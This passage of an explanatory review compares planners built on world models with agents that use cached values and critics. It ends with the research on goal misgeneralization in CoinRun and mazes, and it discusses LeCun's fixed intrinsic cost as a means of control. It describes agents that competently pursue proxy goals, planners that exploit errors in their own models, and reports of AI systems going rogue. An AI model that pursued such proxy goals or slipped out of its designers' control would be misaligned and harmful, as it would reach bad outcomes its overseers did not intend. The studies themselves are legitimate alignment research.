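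*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that puts the world model and the evaluations in one large network but restricts how they interact. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video of Minecraft. The developers then add inputs that tell the network its current task, and train it to predict actions and rewards from them. These task inputs can draw on everything else in the network, but the parts that predict the video cannot draw on the task inputs. The video predictions can therefore depend on the agent's actions but not directly on its task, which guards against predicting an outcome just because the task calls for it. In the last phase, the developers freeze the main network and train only the policy and the value function, using imagined play. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse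 and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training.

The two designs would respond differently to a devaluation. An animal that learned like Dreamer would have separate internal states for pellets and cheese, because they look different. After the illness, it could lower the predicted reward for pellets and retrain its critic and actor in imagination, without touching the lever. Until then, it would keep pressing, because its actor does not look ahead. An animal that learned like MuZero would look ahead immediately, but it might not have a separate state for pellets to attach the new reward to.

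### Preferences as a probability distribution

An active inference agent's preferences are expectations in its own model, a feature that *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) calls central to the theory. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the agent as reasoning backwards from the outcomes it prefers to the plans most likely to bring them about.

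The agent compares plans by their *expected free energy*, *G*, and favours plans for which *G* is low. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, divide it into parts. With their two novelty terms combined, the formula for one future time step is:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,Q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^{*}(s)\,\bigr]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[\,\mathrm{H}[P(o \mid s)]\,\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\text{expected information gain}}_{\text{novelty}}$$

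Here π is a plan, *Q* is the agent's prediction of the states *s* that the plan leads to, and *P*\* is the distribution it prefers. *Risk* measures how far the prediction is from the preference. It is the sum of *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*\*) over all states, and is zero when the two match. *Ambiguity* is high when the plan leads to states where observations *o* are unpredictable, as in a dark room. *Novelty* is how much the agent expects to learn about how its world works. Subtracting it gives the agent a reason to try a lever it has never pressed.

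Suppose pellets are worth 10 and a little thirst has raised sugar water's worth to 9. If the preferred probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these worths, they are 73% for pellets and 27% for sugar water. The box also has a pedal, which opens one of the two trays at random. The animal can see what it gets and has nothing left to learn, so only risk matters.

| Option | Predicted pellets | Predicted sugar water | Expected reward | Risk |
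|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0.31 |
| Pedal | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 0.12 |
| Chain | 0% | 100% | 9 | 1.31 |

An animal that maximizes reward presses the lever, but the active inference animal prefers the pedal, because a 50/50 mixture is closer to its preferred 73/27 mixture than guaranteed pellets are. Minimizing risk in this way means maximizing expected reward plus a bonus for variety in outcomes.

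The bonus matters less when the preferences are sharper. Multiplying both worths by ten before converting them to probabilities puts almost all the preferred probability on pellets. The lever's risk is then close to 0 and the pedal's is about 4.3, so both animals press the lever.

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows when the two approaches agree in general. For them to agree, the preferred distribution must put all its weight on the sequences of states that earn the most reward. Even then, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose optimally only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive form called sophisticated inference can choose optimally over any finite number of steps. The proofs assume that the agent already knows how its world works and what is rewarding.

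The standard form fails over longer horizons because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms, with pellets worth 10 on the left in one room and on the right in the other. An animal that can look before it turns will always find the pellets, so the door is worth 10. But "door, then left" and "door, then right" each succeed only half the time, so each plan scores 5, and a chain that brings something worth 6 looks better. A recursive planner values the door correctly because it accounts for choosing again after seeing the room.

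A common objection is that active inference only moves the question of where values come from, because someone or something still has to supply the preferred distribution. Torresan and colleagues write that researchers have given this "hardly any attention". They note that researchers working on standard reinforcement learning tasks commonly treat the reward itself as the observation the agent prefers. The preferences then come from the same reward function that would have trained a critic.

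Torresan and colleagues tested four sets of hand-set preferences in an agent learning to navigate a grid. The agent preferred the goal either strongly or mildly, and either did or did not also prefer intermediate states. Agents with intermediate preferences performed best overall, but they explored less and learned less about how their actions moved them. So when an agent learns its world model as it acts, its preferences also affect how good that model becomes.

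The preferences are part of the agent's model, but in the formula they appear as *P*\*, separate from the prediction *Q*. If pellets become worthless, the agent can lower their preferred probability without changing what it knows about levers and trays. A planner with a separate reward model would likewise change only that model.

### A world model in every general agent

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent without an explicit world model still has an implicit one if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their agent is a policy that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible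 chance.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose the lever opens the left tray 80% of the time, and the agent has to make one of two things happen in ten presses: the tray opens more than *k* times, or it opens at most *k* times. Its first action has to show which one it is aiming for. A competent agent picks "more than 7" over "at most 7" because it succeeds about 68% of the time, and "at most 8" over "more than 8" because that succeeds about 62% of the time. Its choice switches at 8 out of 10, which reveals the probability.

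For an agent that can handle goals of depth *n*, the error in a probability *P* recovered from its policy is at most:

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* = 0.8 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.085 for goals of depth 50 and 0.027 for depth 500. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate its implicit model must be. The model can still be poor for rare events, because even a small error is large relative to their probability.

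Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error of the recovered models was lower for agents that could usually achieve deeper goals, and it fell with depth at about the rate the formula predicts.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. To get pellets on the next step, it only has to know that the lever is the better choice, not by how much. The theorem also covers only worlds that the agent can fully observe. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

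### Recovering a world model from stored values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's stored values instead. Ordinary value learning adjusts the values until they fit the world. Their method, *P-learning*, keeps the values fixed and adjusts a world model until it fits them. Each stored value *Q*, for an action *a* in a state *s* under a goal *g*, has to satisfy:

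$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g), \qquad M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

*M* is how good it is to arrive in state *s′* under the goal. The values and the reward function are known, so the only unknowns are the probabilities *P*, and each goal supplies one equation. P-learning starts from a guess and repeatedly reduces the mismatch:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha\, M^{\top}(MP - Q)$$

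One goal may not supply enough equations to determine the model. In a maze with one goal and no randomness, a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal. If an action's value implies that it leads to a square three steps from the goal, and there are two such squares, the value is not enough to identify which one. P-learning then settles on the model closest to its starting guess among those that fit.

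The box with pellets, cheese and sugar water works the same way. Suppose the lever has a stored value of 9.2, with pellets and cheese worth 10 and sugar water worth 6. The lever must then bring sugar water 20% of the time, but the other 80% could be pellets, cheese or any mixture of the two. Suppose the animal also has a stored value of 1.2 for the lever when pellets are worthless. The sugar water accounts for all of that value, since 20% of 6 is 1.2, so the lever never brings cheese and brings pellets 80% of the time.

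The number of goals needed depends on how random the world is. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without randomness, a single goal is enough for almost any reward function, because nearly all of them give every state a different value. In a random world, the guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. Storing values for a single reward under many policies and discount factors does not always substitute for more goals.

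They tested this in FourRooms, a grid of 68 squares divided by walls. They trained agents to reach some of the squares, extracted a world model from the stored values, and used the model to plan for two tasks the agents had not trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Plans for new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always as chosen | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | As chosen half the time, otherwise turned left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
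| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

Two aids contributed to the results for one and four goals. In the deterministic version, the researchers added random noise to the reward so that no two squares would have the same value. In the windy version, they constrained the extraction method so that a move could end only on the same square or a neighbouring one. The teleporting version had neither aid, and its 20 goals were far fewer than the 68 the theory requires.

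Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its positions and speeds vary continuously. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. The stored values were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching a more distant point, bringing the joints to given angles, and reaching a given speed of rotation, although no training goal had involved speed.

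Speed affects how soon the arm reaches a position, so accurate values for positions have to depend on it. That may explain how the information got into the values. Letcher and colleagues also compared an agent trained on positions with one trained on speeds in MountainCar, a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. They take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can contain similar world models. But if the models extracted from two different agents are wrong in the same way, some of the error may come from the extraction method.

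P-learning also needs access to the agent's values, policy and reward function, and its developers have not tested it in very large environments or ones the agent can only partly observe.

### One place or two

Grimm and colleagues find that a model can leave out most of the world if it has to support only one value function, but must be the true model if it has to support enough different ones. Letcher and colleagues find that the values for one reward usually contain little information about a random world, but that enough different value functions contain all the information needed to reconstruct it. A value function for many goals can therefore contain the same information as a world model.

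They still differ in use. The Reacher agent's values contained the information it needed to reach a given speed, but the agent could not use this information itself. A separate procedure had to extract the model and plan with it. An animal in the same position would keep pressing the lever for worthless pellets, even if its stored values for other needs implied that the lever brings pellets.

The equivalence also holds in only one direction, because even a perfect world model does not determine any values, whereas enough values, together with the reward function, determine the world model. Dreamer gets the missing information from a reward model, and active inference gets it from a preferred distribution. In both cases, a designer could in principle replace that part and keep the predictions. With MuZero, a designer could do this only to the extent that its hidden states distinguish the outcomes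 that the new rewards treat differently.

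## How well each kind of evaluation generalizes in artificial agents

Replacing an agent's scoring rule while keeping its predictions is useful only if the predictions are still right in the new conditions. Researchers have tested this by taking planners and agents that use cached values or policies, training them on the same data, and then changing something. How each agent should behave depends on what changes.

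| What changes | Example in the box | Cached values | Model-based evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pellets become worthless | Wrong until the agent relearns from new rewards | Right once the agent updates its scoring rule |
| Dynamics | The lever opens the other tray | Wrong until the agent relearns from new rewards | Wrong until the agent updates its predictions, which takes no reward |
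| Layout or appearance | The lever is on a different wall | Right if the values carry over to the new view | Right if the predictions carry over |
| Quality of the data | The animal has only ever acted at random | Poor if the data contain few good sequences | Good if the data show what each action does |

The contrast is less sharp in artificial agents than in the box. A neural network can extend a value to situations that resemble those it was trained on, and many value functions take the goal as an input, so a new goal does not necessarily make them outdated.

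### Good data and poor data

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 23 datasets of recorded movement through simulated rooms and mazes. The recordings contained no rewards. The paper's planner, PLDM, has no value function and picks the actions whose predicted results are closest to a picture of the goal.

The other five methods don't plan. Four learn a policy that takes a goal as input, three using learned values and one by copying the recorded behaviour. The fifth, HILP, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are, and learns a policy for moving in any direction through that representation.

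In the first environment, the agent had to go through a door and reach a point in another room within 200 steps. Each method learned from 3 million recorded steps.

| Method | Good data | No recorded trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| Four goal-conditioned methods | 86.0–96.4% | 8.4–26.3% |

The planner came last when the data was good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it benefits less from good routes because it learns only what actions do. When the data contained no trips through the door, the planner did better on average than the goal-conditioned methods, though its lead over the best of them was within the variation between training runs. HILP did far better than either. Its learned distance estimates the number of steps to a goal, so it works much like a value function, and this result therefore favours a well-structured learned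 value over prediction.

The planner and HILP also did best when the recorded agent had moved at random, or when each recording was only 16 steps long but the longest trips took about 90 steps. When there were only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner did best, reaching almost 50% success.

The methods had the same data and the same kind of image encoder in this environment, but the researchers tuned the planner's learning rate and five other training weights for different datasets. The other methods used one learning rate and mostly default settings. The planner also took 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for one of the value-based methods.

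### New layouts

The planner's clearest success came in unfamiliar mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on a million steps of random movement, spread across 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, and tested them in mazes with different walls. All six methods had reached at least 97% success when they trained and tested in a single maze. After training on five mazes, only the planner reliably succeeded in new ones, and the other methods did worse the more the new mazes differed from the training mazes.

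A likely reason is that the effect of a step depends only on nearby walls, while the best route depends on the whole maze. A model that has learned how walls block movement can apply this knowledge to a maze it has never seen. But the planner's small convolutional network probably helped too, because it applies the same rule to every part of the picture, which suits a maze well.

How a model represents position matters for the same reason. *Before We Adapt* (2026) examined the representations that TD-MPC, another planner, learns, and found that those built from absolute positions generalized worst when the environment was shifted in space.

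Anand, Walker and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They trained MuZero, which plans with a value-equivalent model, on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on new levels. They compared it with an agent that used cached values but had the same code, network architecture and method of reusing past experience. Both agents trained on 30 million frames per game. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible result, to 1, the highest.

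| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Cached values | 0.36 |
| Cached values, with a model learned alongside them | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, with extra training in prediction | 0.57–0.64 |

The second agent learned a model like MuZero's but did not plan with it. Judging by its score, about two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over plain cached values came from learning the model, which improved the network's internal representation, and a third came from planning. Extra training in prediction then improved performance more than planning had, though it barely helped when the agents had seen only 10 levels. So learning to predict the world can make an agent generalize better even if it still looks up its values. MuZero's search also used computation that the cached-value agents did not need.

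In a new maze, a step that used to work may run into a wall, but the agent can see this change in the dynamics. Hidden changes are harder to handle. If someone rewires the lever behind the wall, even a perfect model of the old box gives the wrong answer until the agent learns more. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes systems that learn a world model first and then freeze it, because they assume that later situations will resemble the ones they explored. It suggests that agents may adapt better if they keep learning their representation along with their values. None of the comparisons above tested this by changing only hidden dynamics.

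### New rewards and goals

A planner should have its biggest advantage when the reward changes. Sobal and colleagues tested this by taking agents trained to reach places and giving them a new task, escaping from a pursuer. For the planner, they only reversed the sign of the score, so that plans ending far from the pursuer scored higher. For HILP, they reversed the direction of travel. With no further training for either method, the planner escaped more often than HILP and stayed further from the pursuer. They could not test the goal-conditioned methods because those accept only places to reach.

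MuZero did much worse with new rewards. Anand and colleagues trained it on either 10 or 45 simulated robot-arm tasks and then gave it new tasks with different reward functions.

| Training tasks | Agent | Trained tasks | New tasks | New tasks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cached values | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 45 | Cached values | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
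| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

After training on 45 tasks, MuZero did better on new tasks than the agent with cached values, but it still failed most of them. Once both had also trained on the new tasks, the agent with cached values did slightly better. Anand and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model overrepresents whatever mattered for the original rewards. MuZero also had to discover the new rewards for itself, so the experiment did not test how well a planner does when it is given them.

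*World Action Planner* (2026) gives a theoretical account of when planning should win. Its comparison is between a planner, which learns how the world works once for all tasks, and an imitation learner, which copies expert behaviour for each task. The bound on the planner's loss does not grow with the number of tasks, but the imitation learner's loss can. Ignoring constants, planning is sure to win once the number of tasks exceeds about

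$$\frac{H^4\,|S|\,|A|}{\epsilon}$$

where *H* is the number of steps in a task, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable loss. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and an acceptable loss of 1, this comes to 4 million tasks. The bound describes worst cases, so planning may well win much sooner in practice. But the theorem also requires something that can judge success on tasks the agent has never seen. In the paper's robot planner, a model trained on images and text does this.

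### When a world model learns the expert's habits

Even with the right score, a planner can still fail at a new goal because of how its world model learned. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of experts and then changed the goal. The physics stayed the same, and each position and action was familiar on its own, but the new goals required unusual combinations of them. For example, the agent in the training task, Push-T, pushes a T-shaped block to a target, while in the new task, Avoid-T, it has to move around without touching the block.

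| World model | Success in Push-T | Success in Avoid-T |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7% | 27.3% |
| DINO-WM | 74.0% | 11.3% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Predictor given the true positions | 92.7% | 100% |

Avoiding the block ought to be easier than pushing it, but experts who were far from the block nearly always moved towards it. A model can predict such recordings accurately by learning that the agent approaches the block, without learning what each action does. To test for this, Nam and colleagues gave the models different actions in the same state and measured how much the internal predictions changed. The predictions changed least where the experts had behaved most uniformly. The world model had partly learned the experts' policy, and a new scoring rule cannot correct that.

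The Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer the action from the states before and after it. This encourages it to represent what actions do, and probably explains its result in Avoid-T. The extra training did not help enough in Stack-T, a variant that requires contact with the block, where the model's success rate fell to 32.0%. Even the predictor given the true positions fell to 70.7% there, so poor vision was not the only problem.

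The experiment included no agents with cached values, so it cannot show which kind of evaluation handles such goals better. A policy that had learned only to push the block would be unlikely to avoid it.

### Errors that grow and errors that attract

A planner's errors accumulate as it chains predictions. Nam and colleagues tested five image-based models in Push-T, and the models' squared error was 8 to 23 times as large over five chained predictions as over one. Errors can also grow within a single prediction. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how an error in encoding the current picture carries over into the predicted state and then the predicted picture, and how each stage can amplify it.

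Planning adds a further problem because it selects the plan with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is often too high. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 6, and the model's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.5 on average. If the agent also has a familiar plan that it correctly values at 8, it will reject that plan about 90% of the time in favour of one worth 6. Considering more plans makes this worse, and the largest errors tend to occur where the agent has little data.

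In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They trained agents on 30 datasets from OGBench, a collection of simulated movement and object-handling tasks. Their policy turns random noise into sequences of actions that resemble the recorded ones. A planner can search over the noise, which keeps its plans close to the recorded behaviour, or search over the actions directly.

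| How the agent chooses | Average success |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 28.0% |
| Standard search over actions | 10.0% |
| Standard search over noise | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search method | 52.1% |

Searching over actions performed much worse than not planning, although the world model and values were the same. Hu and Xu attribute this to unfamiliar actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. They chose the search settings for VPFlow's own method, which may have disadvantaged the search over actions, but the gap is large.

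Agents without a world model can have the same problem, because a policy trained to maximize a learned value will drift towards actions that the value function overrates. Methods for learning from recorded data often deal with this by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is roughly what VPFlow does for planning.

### Which predictions a planner needs

Overall, VPFlow did better than the methods with cached values. On the 17 datasets that gave the agent exact positions, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the best of the five other methods. On the 13 datasets of pictures, it succeeded 37.6% of the time, compared with 27.5%. But when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze from pictures, a method with cached values succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 61.0% for VPFlow. On picture-based puzzles, another method with cached values succeeded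 28.2% of the time, compared with 18.3% for VPFlow.

This comparison was unequal because Hu and Xu tuned their planner's settings for each dataset by its success rate, but took the other methods' results from the benchmark. However, their policy without planning had about the same average success rate as the best of those methods (28% against 26%), so most of the improvement seems to come from planning.

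VPFlow's world model learns only to support correct value estimates. Its value function takes the goal as input and estimates how many steps remain, which Hu and Xu can calculate directly from the recordings. When they trained the model to predict its next internal state instead, success on one object-handling dataset fell from 78.4% to 28.0%. On another it fell from 79.2% to zero, because the encoder learned a representation that was trivial to predict. VPFlow lacks the safeguards other systems have against this failure, so the second result is weak evidence against predicting states.

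Still, the findings seem to conflict with those of Anand and colleagues, whose MuZero agent improved when it learned to predict more than rewards, values and actions. One difference is that VPFlow learns values for many goals. The work on extracting world models from stored values showed that enough different value functions can contain as much information as a full model. MuZero learned only from the rewards of its games, and the extra predictions may have given it information that those rewards lacked.

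Hu and Xu also tested PLDM, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a later version of TD-MPC. All three scored zero on 12 of the 13 picture datasets. PLDM's result is striking because it had generalized best in the mazes. Hu and Xu's version of PLDM left out the training objective for inferring actions from successive states, which Sobal and colleagues had included. A similar objective distinguishes the Sensorimotor World Model. The missing objective is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because TD-MPC2 works quite differently and also failed. The tasks were also much harder than moving a point through a small maze.

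### What a short search leaves to the critic

Because errors accumulate, planners usually look only a few steps ahead and leave the rest to a critic. Hu and Xu's version of TD-MPC2 predicts five steps with a discount factor of 0.99 and then adds a learned value. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step forever. The total discounted value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which divides as follows:

| Steps predicted | From predicted rewards | From the learned value |
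|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 95.1 |
| 25 | 22.2 | 77.8 |
| 69 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With five predicted steps, the learned value supplies 95% of the score. Predictions can still determine which plan the agent chooses if the plans differ in their first few steps, but not if they differ only later.

Suppose the lever opens a corridor with pellets eight steps along it, and the chain opens one with sugar water eight steps along it. Without discounting, the animal has learned that the fifth step is worth 10 in the pellet corridor and 6 in the other. Illness then makes the pellets worthless. If the animal looks five steps ahead, it predicts no reward in either corridor, compares the learned values of 10 and 6, and heads for the pellets. If it looks eight steps ahead, it compares 0 with 6 and chooses the sugar water. An animal that looks only five steps ahead therefore fails the devaluation test, as one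 with cached values would, even though it plans every time it acts.

One remedy is to give the critic the current goal or need as an input, so that its values can change when the goal does. TD-MPC2 did this in Hu and Xu's tests. It also trained five value estimates and lowered the scores of plans on which the estimates disagreed, which helps avoid overrating some states. Both remedies depend on the critic having learned about similar states and goals.

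PLDM measures the distance to the goal in its representation instead of using a critic. But two places on either side of a wall can be close in that representation and still be many steps apart. HILP learns a distance that reflects the number of steps, which may be why it did so well when the route went through a door.

### LeCun's fixed costs

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a design with a hard-wired intrinsic cost and a trainable critic. The design is an attempt to keep a planner's evaluations under its designers' control. In slides, LeCun (2023) calls the approach "objective-driven AI" and shows the other modules around the world model and the cost. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and the actor looks for the best sequence of actions. A configurator adjusts the modules for the current task, and a short-term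 memory records states with their costs, which the critic can learn from.

According to Meta AI, the intrinsic cost can penalize damage to the agent, wasted energy and breaking hard-coded limits on behaviour, and it can include costs for the particular task. The agent ultimately aims to keep this cost low over the long run.

LeCun claims that this would make AI controllable and steerable. His argument is somewhat persuasive. Training cannot change the intrinsic cost, so an agent could not learn to stop caring about a limit its designers had written into that cost. The agent would also check each plan against its limits before acting. Designers could add a new limit without retraining the world model, much as Sobal and colleagues reversed their planner's score.

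Someone has to write the intrinsic cost. A rule about energy use is fairly simple to write because a machine can measure its energy directly. A rule against harming people needs a component that recognizes harm in the world model's predictions, which are lists of learned numbers. That component would probably have to be learned too, and it could be wrong in new conditions. Nobody yet knows how to write a cost that reliably covers rules of this kind.

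The fixed cost also doesn't protect against the other failures of planning. If the world model wrongly predicts that a dangerous plan is harmless, the plan gets a low cost, and the search tends to find such plans. With a short search, most of the score comes from the trainable critic. Although the critic learns from a fixed cost, it can still misjudge states unlike those it learned from.

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He remains confident about safety. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) covers his response to recent incidents in which AI systems went rogue. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that security incidents involving AI agents had mainly exposed weak protections, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control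 the risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* ("Turing Award winner Yann LeCun"), published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

Experiments on LeCun's approach have so far tested mainly its predictive half. He helped develop both PLDM and LeWorldModel, which choose plans by how close the predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal. Neither has a fixed intrinsic cost or a trained critic, so experiments with them do not test his claim about safety.

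## Goal misgeneralization in critics, policies and reward models

When Nam and colleagues gave planners new goals, most of the planners failed because their world models predicted badly. They had the right goal but lost their competence, whereas an agent with goal misgeneralization competently pursues the wrong goal. This can do more harm, because the agent can use all its skill to reach bad outcomes instead of getting stuck and achieving little.

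*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. It also examined one agent's critic and actor separately, so it is the best evidence on which parts of an agent can have a wrong goal.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to" precise, the paper compares two explanations of the agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following fixed reactions to what was in front of it.

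They tried this on scripted paths through a grid. In one test, the goal had moved but the paths still led efficiently to its old position, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a goal explained them. In another, the starting point had moved instead. The script could follow only one memorized route and otherwise moved at random, and the probability that a goal explained its paths was 7%. The calculation is impractical in large environments, so in their other experiments they judged goals by watching what the agents did.

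Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization can arise only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to teach the agent skills that still work in new situations, and there must be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is easier to learn or is rewarded more often.

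An agent can cause the change in conditions itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects shields for protection against monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on episodes of that length can learn that shields are always worth collecting. In longer episodes, the agent often destroys all the monsters and then no longer needs shields.

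### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The training reward was correct, but during training, going to the right-hand end earned exactly as much as going for the coin.

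An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and more random placement reduced it further. But in their maze experiments, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents still relied on location even when the cheese had been placed anywhere in a fairly large region around the corner during training.

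It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more. Their agents learned to reach an object of one shape and colour, and then met pairs of objects in new combinations. The agents' choices were quite orderly, although training had not required this. For 89.73% of held-out pairs, the researchers could predict which object an agent would reach more often by giving each object a single score.

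### Keys collected for their own sake

In the Keys and Chests maze, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys they were carrying.

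A value function can encourage this even if it makes no mistakes in training. Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 10 chests, and opening a chest gives a reward of 1. Every key will open a chest, so the correct value of a key is 1 without discounting. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, only the first three keys are worth anything, but the value cached from training is still 1 for the fourth. A planner whose reward model scores only opened chests would predict that the fourth key opens nothing and leave it, provided that it looked far enough ahead and its world model kept track of keys and chests.

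### The critic stops at the wall and the actor goes through it

The agents in these experiments were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

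They also mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence, because such maps are hard to interpret and don't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall, since its output was highest when the agent was just to the left of it, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared this proxy, it would have stopped there or come back. It had instead learned to move right, and it continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

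This is less surprising given how PPO works. The critic helps to train the actor, but the actor does not use it to choose actions. In training, the level ended when the agent got the coin beside the wall, so the actor could succeed by moving right and never had to learn to stop there. The critic had to estimate how close the agent was to a reward, and the wall was a useful landmark because it always stood beside the coin.

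Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general reason to expect such differences. They compared PPO agents whose actor and critic had separate representations with agents whose actor and critic shared one. The separate actor representation contained 20% less information than the shared one about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic representation contained 35% more. The critic's also contained far more information about which states follow one another. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different proxies even though they shared most of their network.

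Anyone who tried to infer the agent's goal from its value function would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and would have been wrong every time. Langosco and colleagues point out that the same kind of mismatch between critic and policy could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values.

### The same levels with a reward model

Suppose a planning agent learns from the original CoinRun levels. Its world model learns what each action leads to, and its reward model learns to predict the reward from a picture. Every picture with a reward of 10 shows the agent at a coin beside the end wall, and every other picture has a reward of 0. At least three rules fit these data perfectly:

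| Rule the reward model could learn | Coin beside the wall | Coin away from the wall | Wall without a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The end wall is worth 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each is worth 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Only the first column occurs in training, so the training data cannot show which rule is right. If the wall is easier for the network to detect than the coin, the reward model may well learn the second rule, and the planner will then run past the coin. A more accurate world model does not help, because the mistake is in which outcome the reward model gives 10 points.

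Armstrong and colleagues showed that the ambiguity is real. Their company's algorithm compared the training data with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

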